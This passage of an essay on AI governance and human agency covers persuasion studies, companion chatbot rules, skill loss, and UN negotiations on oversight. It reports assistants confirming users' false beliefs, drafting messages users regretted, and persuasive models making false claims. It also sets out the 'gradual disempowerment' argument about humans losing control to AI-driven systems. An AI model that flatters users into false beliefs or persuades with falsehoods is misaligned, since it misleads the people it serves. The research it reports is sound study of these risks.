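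The threshold for manipulation has a sensible purpose, since without one the ban might cover ordinary advertising and anti-smoking campaigns. The European Union left the threshold unchanged when it amended Article 5 in 2026.

Article 7 of the Council of Europe's AI Convention requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. Because parties may "maintain" measures, a government can point to laws it already has. The article has no harm threshold, but it doesn't name any forbidden technique.

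### How persuasive AI systems are

The gap around political opinions matters because AI systems can be persuasive. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 short debates involving 900 people. Participants argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent could also see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Those odds, 1.81 to 1, mean that GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. Without the details, GPT-4's persuasiveness did not differ significantly from a human opponent's.

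This seemed to show that personal data gave GPT-4 its advantage. But *Author Correction* (September 2026) reported a calculation error. The difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data was not statistically significant (P = 0.07).

A much larger study also found that personal data matter little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked far better, raising the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6. Extra training for persuasion made a small open model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In one of the experiments,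 between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

AI systems now also beat expert persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to research the issues. AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who initially opposed the policy under discussion, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

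The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it.

Changing someone's mind with true and relevant facts is not manipulation, and political chatbots seem to persuade mostly with factual claims. But some of those claims are false, and nobody can check 294 words as fast as a chatbot produces them. Labeling messages as AI-generated doesn't solve this, since people who believed a message came from AI could still be persuaded. Slowing political chatbots to a human pace might protect voters better, though it would also slow chatbots that tell the truth.

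These experiments paid people to take part, whereas voters can ignore a political chatbot. A chatbot's effect on opinions is also a poor guide to its effect on actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and on behaviour. A regulator who tested only whether a chatbot changes opinions could therefore miss its effect on what people do.

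### Companion chatbots

China has the most specific rules on emotional dependence. Its interim measures on human-like AI services, which five government bodies issued on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July. Article 2 covers services offered to the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in continuing emotional interaction, according to a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). An ordinary customer service bot would probably fall outside that definition.

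China's measures on human-like AI interaction services, which have taken effect, require providers to detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use (Xinhua, 2026). *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that providers may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotions or promote harmful habits. Separate rules from March 2026 require expert review of certain high-risk AI activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, according to Latham & Watkins.

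The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026) that the measures define vulnerable groups too crudely and that the law should also consider a user's mental state. The EU's list has a similar weakness. A healthy, well-paid man of 40 whose wife has just died fits neither the EU's categories nor a test based on age.

California's companion chatbot law requires operators to give notices and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Operators must also take steps against sexually explicit material for users they know to be minors. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier version of the bill that would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which make slot machines hard to leave. The final law mostly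 deals with danger and disclosure, and doesn't specifically prohibit a chatbot from making an adult feel guilty for saying goodbye.

### What happens in ordinary conversations

In persuasion experiments, the AI is told to persuade people, but most people talk to assistants that have no such instruction. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. The two lead researchers work for Anthropic. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly tell her that the land is scrub, pressure her into caring less about nature,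 or draft a public comment that does not express her view.

Because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for these distortions. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind, compared with under 1% of those on software.

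In most of the conversations that could distort beliefs, users looked for confirmation, for example that somebody was persecuting them, and the assistant gave it without inventing falsehoods. In other conversations, users sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had written and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They also did so more often than average when they had adopted a false belief, but much less often when they had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that did not fit their values. A company that trains its models on immediate approval could therefore reward distortions that users do not notice. The researchers tested one model that Anthropic uses to score responses in training, and found that it neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged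 disempowering answers.

The exact rates are uncertain. The automated ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but the scale has only four levels, so many ratings could still confuse "moderate" with "severe". The data come from one company, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. Even so, 0.076% of 100 million daily conversations would be 76,000. A ban on manipulation would do little about them, because significant harm would be hard to show in most cases and the assistant usually gave users what they asked for.

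### Skills and options

Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowerment only when a person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to judge what to do. Someone who uses GPS and has forgotten how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered, because she can still go where she wants.

People who rely on AI may lose skills or fail to learn them. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop. In a randomised experiment that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported in January 2026, 52 programmers learned to use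 an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for those without. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things generally did better than those who let it write the code. Loss of skill also undermines human oversight, because a doctor who can no longer find growths unaided is a poor overseer of the AI.

The law does little to develop people's skills. The AI Act originally required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's 2026 amendments replaced this with a duty to "support the development" of literacy, and state that companies need not guarantee any particular level. Both versions cover a company's own staff and others who operate AI for it, but not the people the AI affects. The Convention calls on states to encourage digital skills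 throughout the population.

China requires recommendation services to let users switch off personalised recommendations, or choose ones that don't rely on their personal characteristics. Users can also delete the labels an algorithm has attached to them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. Both rules give users a real choice, as long as the alternative feed is interesting enough that some people would want to use it.

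An option can exist on paper but be too burdensome to use, as can an overseer's power to object. Ravindra, in *AI governance beyond compliance*, suggests measuring agency as companies already measure efficiency, for example by checking whether users can contest decisions and whether a system encourages overdependence. In Telangana, this might have meant counting how many people who challenged a refusal got a new decision.

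### Losing collective power gradually

AI law barely addresses collective power. The AI Act classifies systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, with duties applying from December 2027. Article 5 of the Convention calls on parties to protect democratic processes and people's ability to form opinions freely. These provisions guard elections against interference but do not address the possibility of governments and companies coming to need people less.

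Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could cost humanity its influence even if no AI system ever rebels and nobody commits an obviously harmful act. Their argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and states broadly serve human preferences, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on their work and thought.
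3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some existing incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue them more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to shape laws and public opinion.
6. If they all drift in the same direction, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

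Suppose a state raises 80% of its revenue from people's wages and spending and 20% from company profits. A general strike threatens most of its budget, so the government has to listen. If AI does most of the work and the proportions reverse, the same strike threatens only 20% of revenue. Citizens can still vote, but they have lost much of the economic leverage that backed their votes.

The argument depends on AI becoming better than people at almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while hospitals, armies and building sites still needed people, governments would still need people too. But AI has improved quickly since 2025, so anyone who relies on this objection needs a reason to expect progress to stop before AI can do that work.

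Another objection is that people can have power without being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway's government still listens to its citizens despite its large oil income. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that human police, soldiers and officials still carry out what pensioners vote for, and that Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. Norway's case suggests that strong institutions can survive the change if they are in place beforehand.

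People might also notice the drift and stop it. Governments have restricted profitable technologies before, although the pressure to adopt AI is probably stronger because a company or country that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. The users who approved of conversations that misled them are a reason to doubt that people would always notice, but they are weak evidence about whole societies, which have newspapers, opposition parties and statisticians.

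The last step of the argument is the least secure. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. If people owned and controlled the machines, they could keep their power even if they lost their jobs. But ownership protects them only while a state enforces it, and the argument is partly about whether states would continue to do so. The argument describes a plausible way for people to lose influence, but gives no good basis for estimating how likely that is.

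This risk is hard to address in a baseline because no single company or decision has to be at fault. A government could still commit to publishing how many of its decisions no longer involve a person, and to keeping legislators, judges and senior officials human. Neither commitment would stop the economic pressure, but voters would at least see the change while they could still reverse it.

### An assistant that decides everything

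Marta asks an AI assistant what to eat, whether to take a job, how to answer her sister and which party to vote for. She follows its advice because she finds decisions exhausting, nobody has manipulated her, and she is happier than before.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person may not sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abandon it. Marta has not abandoned hers, since she can ignore the assistant tomorrow. Sharma and colleagues also accept that people sometimes hand authority to others without being disempowered. Help with decisions can even increase a person's agency, for example when a disability makes planning difficult.

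A person who relies on an AI assistant becomes worse off if she gradually loses the ability to decide for herself, or if the assistant's judgements replace her values so completely that she could not tell whether its advice was bad for her. The problem is clearest in voting. If millions of people let the same assistant choose which party they vote for, its maker could affect an election without deceiving anyone.

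OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) that human agency is now one of the five values in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The others are faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. OpenAI ordinarily treats instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. Marta instructs the assistant to decide for her, so following her instructions can conflict with protecting her agency. A sensible assistant might choose her dinner but ask what matters to her before discussing the election. The Model Spec is soft law that OpenAI can rewrite. A binding baseline should not forbid Marta's arrangement, but it could require that she be able to leave without losing her records or facing pressure to stay.

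### A ban for users' own good

Suppose a government bans companion chatbots because they make people dependent. A 70-year-old widower loses the chatbot he talks to every evening, which he knew was software and preferred to television.

Italy did something close to this in February 2023, when its data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. China has not gone that far. Its measures also encourage companion services, such as those for elderly people, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026).

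The layers of agency conflict here. The ban protects some people from manipulation but takes an option away from everyone. If citizens voted for it after an open debate, they also exercised their collective power. A blanket ban is still hard to defend on grounds of agency, because the government could forbid the manipulative goodbye messages and let the widower keep his chatbot. The case for a ban is much stronger for young children, because they are less able to recognise manipulation and other people already make many of their choices. If narrower rules failed and the harm was serious, a government might justify a ban for adults too, but it would be taking away some of their agency to protect their health.

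### A feed that people enjoy and regret

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to have that want. A man who opens a video app intending to watch for five minutes may watch for two hours, enjoy each video, and wish the next morning that he had slept. The app's recommender selected videos he wanted to watch, without accounting for whether he wanted to have that desire.

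People often use social media more than they want to. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated in 2022, from an experiment with American smartphone users, that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. One evening of unwanted use is not "significant harm" under the AI Act, although the Act's preamble recognises that harm can build up over time. China's rules on recommendation algorithms go further and forbid models that induce addiction or excessive spending.

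A feed can change what people endorse, so requiring recommenders to show people only what they would later endorse may not protect their agency. If a feed makes a man angrier about politics every night for a year, he may look back and approve of every video. A company or ministry that decided what he ought to endorse would be substituting its judgement for his. It would be safer to let him set his aims before he starts watching, such as "stop at eleven" or "less about politics", and to require the app to follow them even when he keeps scrolling. He should be able to change those settings, but not while he is watching.

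## How far documents and governments already agree

Researchers began measuring agreement on AI ethics before most AI laws existed. They collected guidelines from companies, governments and campaign groups and counted the principles in them. These counts mainly record what organisations chose to publish in the late 2010s and early 2020s, though people often cite them as evidence that the world already shares a set of AI principles. UN votes and negotiations are better evidence of what governments accept now.

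### Three counts

The best-known count, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), covers 84 documents. They searched the web and existing collections for guidelines in the five European languages they could read. They tagged passages with terms such as "explainability" or "consent" and grouped the tags into eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents (87%), and no principle appeared in all 84. Freedom and autonomy, the group closest to human agency, appeared in 34 (40%).

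Human oversight has no score because it was not one of the eleven groups. Jobin and colleagues treat it as a means to ends such as transparency or the prevention of harm. They also put the right to challenge a decision and obtain redress under justice. A guideline saying that people like Bismillah Bee must be able to prove that a car is not theirs would have raised the score for justice and might have added nothing to the score for autonomy. So the 40% score for autonomy does not show that most organisations were indifferent to human agency.

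In 2020, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center picked 36 prominent guidelines from a range of regions and types of organisation, including some from China, rather than trying to find every one. They sorted the principles into eight themes. Transparency and explainability appeared in 94% of the documents and human control of technology in 69%. The human control theme combined calls for human review of automated decisions, calls for a way to opt out of them, and general statements that people should stay in control. Telangana's government could have signed a general statement of that kind without changing anything.

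Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues published the largest of the three counts in 2023, covering 200 documents and 17 principles. Transparency was again the most common principle, appearing in about four out of five documents. Human oversight again had no category of its own, and autonomy shared one with democratic values and "technological sovereignty", which usually means a country's independence from foreign technology. A document calling for national data centres and one supporting a patient's right to refuse an automated diagnosis would therefore both have counted towards the same principle.

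| Study | Documents | Transparency | Human control | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 87% | No separate category | 40%, together with freedom |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 94% | 69% | No separate category |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | About 80% | No separate category | Shares a category with democratic values and technological sovereignty |

The percentages are not comparable across the rows because the researchers chose their documents and defined their categories differently. Still, transparency comes at or near the top in all three. One plausible reason, which Jobin and colleagues mention, is that transparency may be less a principle in its own right than a condition for other ethical practices. A regulator worried about discrimination, an engineer worried about safety and a marketing department that wants customers' trust can all ask for it. Transparency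 is also easy to promise as long as nobody specifies who must be told what.

These studies are now mostly of historical interest. Jobin and colleagues finished their search in 2019, before China, the EU or South Korea had passed any of their main AI laws. Almost nine in ten of the documents they found came out after 2016. The studies therefore cover a short period when organisations were writing principles quickly and had done little to apply them.

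### Whose documents they counted

The samples are also geographically uneven. American and British organisations issued 34 of the 84 documents in the 2019 count, and EU institutions and member states issued another 19. No African or South American country appears in its own right, and the list contains no documents from China. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, appears three times, as often as Germany, while India appears once. Corrêa and colleagues searched more widely, but most of their documents came from North America and Europe.

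Counting documents also gives each one equal weight, regardless of who published it. Private companies issued 19 of the 84 documents and government agencies issued 18, so the total reflects corporate communications as much as public policy. The documents are not independent of each other either. If twenty companies copy their principles from the OECD, the count rises by twenty, even though only one group developed those principles.

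The samples are lopsided, but the same principles also appear in places they left out. UNESCO's 193 members accepted human oversight and transparency in 2021, and China's Ethical Norms are stricter about human control than most Western guidelines. The agreement is therefore real, although the samples exaggerate its extent. This evidence does not settle whether governments elsewhere chose these principles freely or adopted them from richer countries.

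### The same words in Beijing and Brussels

Two governments can mean different things by the same word. Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compared eight principles from a Chinese government expert committee with the seven requirements of the EU's expert group. Both lists include fairness, privacy and safety, and both texts deal with transparency. But the European group required AI processes to be transparent, while the Chinese committee asked developers to "continuously improve" transparency. On fairness, the European group sought to protect individuals from discrimination based on gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese committee was more concerned with gaps between regions and with data monopolies. Fung and Etienne describe the European principles as limits that AI must not cross and the Chinese ones as a direction for society to move in.

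Privacy is their clearest example. In Europe it protects people's data from both companies and the state, but in China, they write, it protects people from companies and criminals while the state keeps full access. A study that counted documents would record both as supporting privacy.

The contrast in wording no longer holds up well. The same Chinese committee's earlier list had no heading for human oversight, the closest being "safe and controllable", but in 2021 the committee called for AI to stay under human control at all times. China has since passed binding rules on labels, recommendation algorithms and explanations of automated decisions, whereas states that join the Council of Europe's Convention need only "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with AI. Those texts alone would suggest that China sets firm limits and Europe has aspirations. Fung and Etienne expected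 China to regulate once AI had caused visible harm in particular areas, which is roughly what happened.

They also trace the differences to Confucian and Enlightenment thought, which is harder to establish from two short documents. Their own discussion includes a counterexample, since Japan has a similar Buddhist and Confucian heritage but its people trust their government less than people in many EU countries do. The difference over privacy may have more to do with who holds power in China than with Confucian teaching.

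These criticisms do not undermine Fung and Etienne's deeper argument that people from different moral traditions often ask different questions, so it is misleading to treat their views as different answers to the same one. In the case of Bee's food card, an official who thinks first about rights would ask whether the state had wronged her. An official who thinks first about the community would ask whether the programme was feeding the poor, and might see her case as a sign of a bad database. Both would have good reason to send someone to check who owned the car, so their rules could be functionally equivalent, meaning that they achieve the same protection in different ways. But if individual checks became so expensive that the state could feed fewer families, this hard case would reveal a disagreement between the officials that a shared word does not.

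### Whether vague principles constrain anyone

Jobin and colleagues found that organisations wanted very different things disclosed in the name of transparency, including source code, the use of data, the limitations of a system and investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions, which they could carry out themselves. Few documents explained how to rank the principles when they conflict, or who should enforce them, so the principles might make no difference even if everyone meant the same thing by them.

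The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that AI ethics had borrowed its method from medicine without the conditions that make it work in medicine. Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and the law requires doctors to put the patient first. The medical profession also has long experience in working out what good practice means in particular cases, tested methods for applying principles, and the power to take away a doctor's licence. AI developers had none of these. Posidex, the company behind Samagra Vedika, for example, worked for the state of Telangana and had no professional duty to Bee. Mittelstadt also warned that agreement on broad principles can hide deep political disagreement.

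Luke Munn went further in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022). He called AI ethics principles meaningless, because terms such as "fairness" are so contested that anyone can claim to follow the principles. He called them isolated, because engineers learn and work in places that pay little attention to ethics, and toothless, because a company that ignores them loses nothing.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas about software work. Some participants first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing. Their answers did not differ noticeably from those of participants who had not seen it. The study tested only one code and hypothetical choices, so it doesn't rule out that some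 statements of principles affect behavior, but it should worry a company that plans to do nothing more than publish its values.

Elizabeth Seger replied in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She conceded that principles are a poor starting point for writing design rules, but argued that they matter mainly because they slowly influence the culture of the people who build AI. This is plausible but hard to test, and slow cultural change does little for people whom AI systems harm in the meantime.

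A stronger reply to Munn's claim that the principles are toothless is that some of them became law. In 2019 the EU's expert group put human agency and oversight first on its list of requirements, but had no means of enforcing it. Five years later the EU made oversight a legal duty in Article 14 of the AI Act. Munn's claim was fair about corporate guidelines in 2022, but less fair about where lawmakers were heading.

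The same history also supports the critics. The AI Act devotes an article to human oversight, while it protects agency through a ban on manipulation with a high threshold of harm. The negotiators of the Council of Europe's Convention started with a right to human review and dropped it. In each case the vague principle survived the negotiations more easily than the specific rule. The number of organisations that endorse a principle is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a duty. It would be better to look at how states responded to proposed texts.

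### What the General Assembly has accepted

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote its first resolution devoted to AI governance, drafted by the United States. It encourages states to promote human oversight, for example through review of automated decisions, as well as notice and explanation for the people those decisions affect. That is close to what Bee needed, and no government objected, including India's. But the resolution excludes military AI and is not legally binding.

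In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, again by consensus. The resolution created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. According to the United Nations page on the Dialogue, the subjects for discussion include "the transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems, in a manner that complies with international law, but the list does not mention human agency by name.

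Agreeing to put a subject on an agenda is much less than accepting a duty. A state could support resolution 79/325 and then argue at the Dialogue that human oversight is a waste of money. The consensus does show that no government thought the subject illegitimate, which has some significance because states have fought for years over whether the UN may discuss certain topics at all.

Even the consensus on institutions did not last long. When the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

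### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries. Organisations and individuals had sent over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries to develop and run AI themselves) first. Most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight, which the organisers treated as a single theme, also ranked high.

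The ranking is useful, but it measures what people wanted to talk about, and someone who considers oversight already settled might reasonably rank it low. It also combines the three subjects into one theme, so it can't show how much of the support was for oversight and how much for transparency.

After the meeting the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, described four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

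1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that states weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, data and skills still determine which countries benefit from AI.
3. States must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and in particular protect children from harm.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

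One of the Dialogue's four themes was "Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights: transparency, accountability and human oversight". The co-chairs kept human rights and added children, but left out transparency, accountability and human oversight.

The co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, so the four areas of convergence it lists are their judgement of the mood rather than a negotiated text. The absence of oversight from that list does not show that governments reject it, and the co-chairs may have thought that human rights already covered it. Still, they left oversight out despite having two days of speeches to draw on and a heading that mentioned it. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes how including every country makes the forum legitimate but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.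 The co-chairs of the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas.

Governments agreed less on human rights than the summary suggests. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, examined the statements that delegations submitted. The Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did Türkiye, Japan or a group of states that promotes cooperation on AI capacity-building. But the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for human-centric AI "grounded in international human rights law". The scholars conclude that governments disagree about the need for an approach based on human rights.

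That conclusion is probably too strong for some of the states. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's Convention, a treaty on AI and human rights, so it can hardly oppose the idea in principle. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, but it cited human rights law when it spoke for itself. Members of such a large bloc have to agree on a joint statement, and they agree more easily about money and computing power than about rights. What a government leaves out of a short speech mostly reflects its priorities. Those priorities still matter for a baseline, because governments tend to spend on what they put first.

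### A vote about something else

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every UN member, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. More states withheld their support than gave it. Two earlier resolutions had passed by consensus, so this vote looks like a collapse in agreement.

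The draft would confirm the UN as a place where governments discuss how civilian AI can serve development, and covers support for the scientific panel and the Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) summarises the UN's press release on the debate. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the text departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote itself showed there was no consensus. The United States had a more substantive complaint, that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

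Supporters and abstainers also had mixed reasons. Russia denied that its text duplicated existing processes. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real part in making the rules. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue.

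None of these stated reasons concerns whether people should oversee AI systems, or whether AI should be transparent and respect human agency. A government can refuse to support a text even if it shares the text's main aim. When the same committee voted on a text about sand and dust storms, the United States refused to support it because it mentioned meetings in Tehran.

Procedural objections can hide substantive ones, and a government that dislikes a proposal often finds it easier to attack the process. But the vote shows that states disagree about who should run AI governance and through which institutions. A baseline would need such institutions, so this disagreement is a practical obstacle even if it isn't about the principles. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's drafts in the second half of December, and most states vote there as they did in committee.

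Rival groupings have formed outside the UN as well. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative with a planned headquarters in Shanghai. In June, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a joint statement supporting a "pro-growth" approach to AI.

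### Guterres's call for a framework

Governments are at least paying attention to AI. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026, up from five four years earlier. More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change.

On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security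 Council that states should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", meaning the most capable models.

This comes closer to proposing a global baseline than anything the Assembly has adopted, but it concerns a different kind of oversight. Guterres wants independent bodies to supervise powerful models and the companies that make them. An inspectorate that tested every frontier model before release could fully meet his demand without anyone checking a welfare applicant's papers. It would not cover Samagra Vedika, which is far from being a frontier system.

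Guterres's timetable is also optimistic. The Council of Europe adopted its Convention in May 2024, and its member states already shared a human rights court. More than two years later, the Convention had only one ratification. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. Within a year, a non-binding framework is possible, since states adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, but a treaty is very unlikely.

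### Nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons

At a Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

The best precedent is about nuclear weapons. When US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed in plain language that people should keep control over the decision to use them, although the two rivals agreed on little else about AI. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the decision must rest with human beings alone, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to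 set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The Lima statement is not a treaty, and neither side can verify that the other complies. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, did not join it or the 2022 commitment. The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind that decision. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve many more, and he correctly reported a false alarm. If a leader had only a few minutes and trusted an AI warning system more than Petrov trusted his satellites, the leader would still make the decision, which would satisfy the statement, but would exercise no real oversight.

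Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, have gone much worse. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the treaty's 128 parties met again in November 2026 but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. The parties settled for further talks and left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

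Part of the explanation is the voting rule. The parties to that treaty decide by consensus, so two of them can block negotiations that 126 want. The General Assembly, which decides by majority, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against it. The Assembly vote is a better measure of governments' opinion than the deadlock in Geneva, but a treaty without the major military powers would leave out many of the weapons that people worry about most.

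Agreement also depends on how much governments must give up. No president wants a machine to take over the decision to launch nuclear weapons, so Biden and Xi gave up nothing they wanted. Almost every state has already renounced biological weapons by treaty, so Amodei's ban would require little new from governments that comply. Autonomous weapons are different because armies expect to gain from them. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a revision of the Pentagon's rules on such weapons and told officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, but they fit the idea that a narrow agreement succeeds when governments have little to give up, and that being narrow is not enough.

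Human review of welfare decisions lies somewhere in between. It does not threaten military interests, but it costs money, and some governments automated these decisions to save that money. If cost decides their position, those governments will readily accept the principle of human review but resist a required minimum number of reviewers.

States that want more than a shared minimum do not have to wait for the others. When talks on landmines stalled in the 1990s, a group of willing governments left the UN forum and negotiated the Ottawa Treaty of 1997. Another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The governments that joined accepted binding duties years before a consensus forum would have produced any, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, so the bans do not apply to the largest armies.

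## Agreement on principles without agreement on reasons

The General Assembly encouraged human oversight in 2024 without requiring governments to explain why they supported it. If delegates had needed to agree on a reason, they would probably never have reached an agreement. Philosophers and lawyers have debated since the 1940s whether such agreements have any value, and much of that debate has been about human rights.

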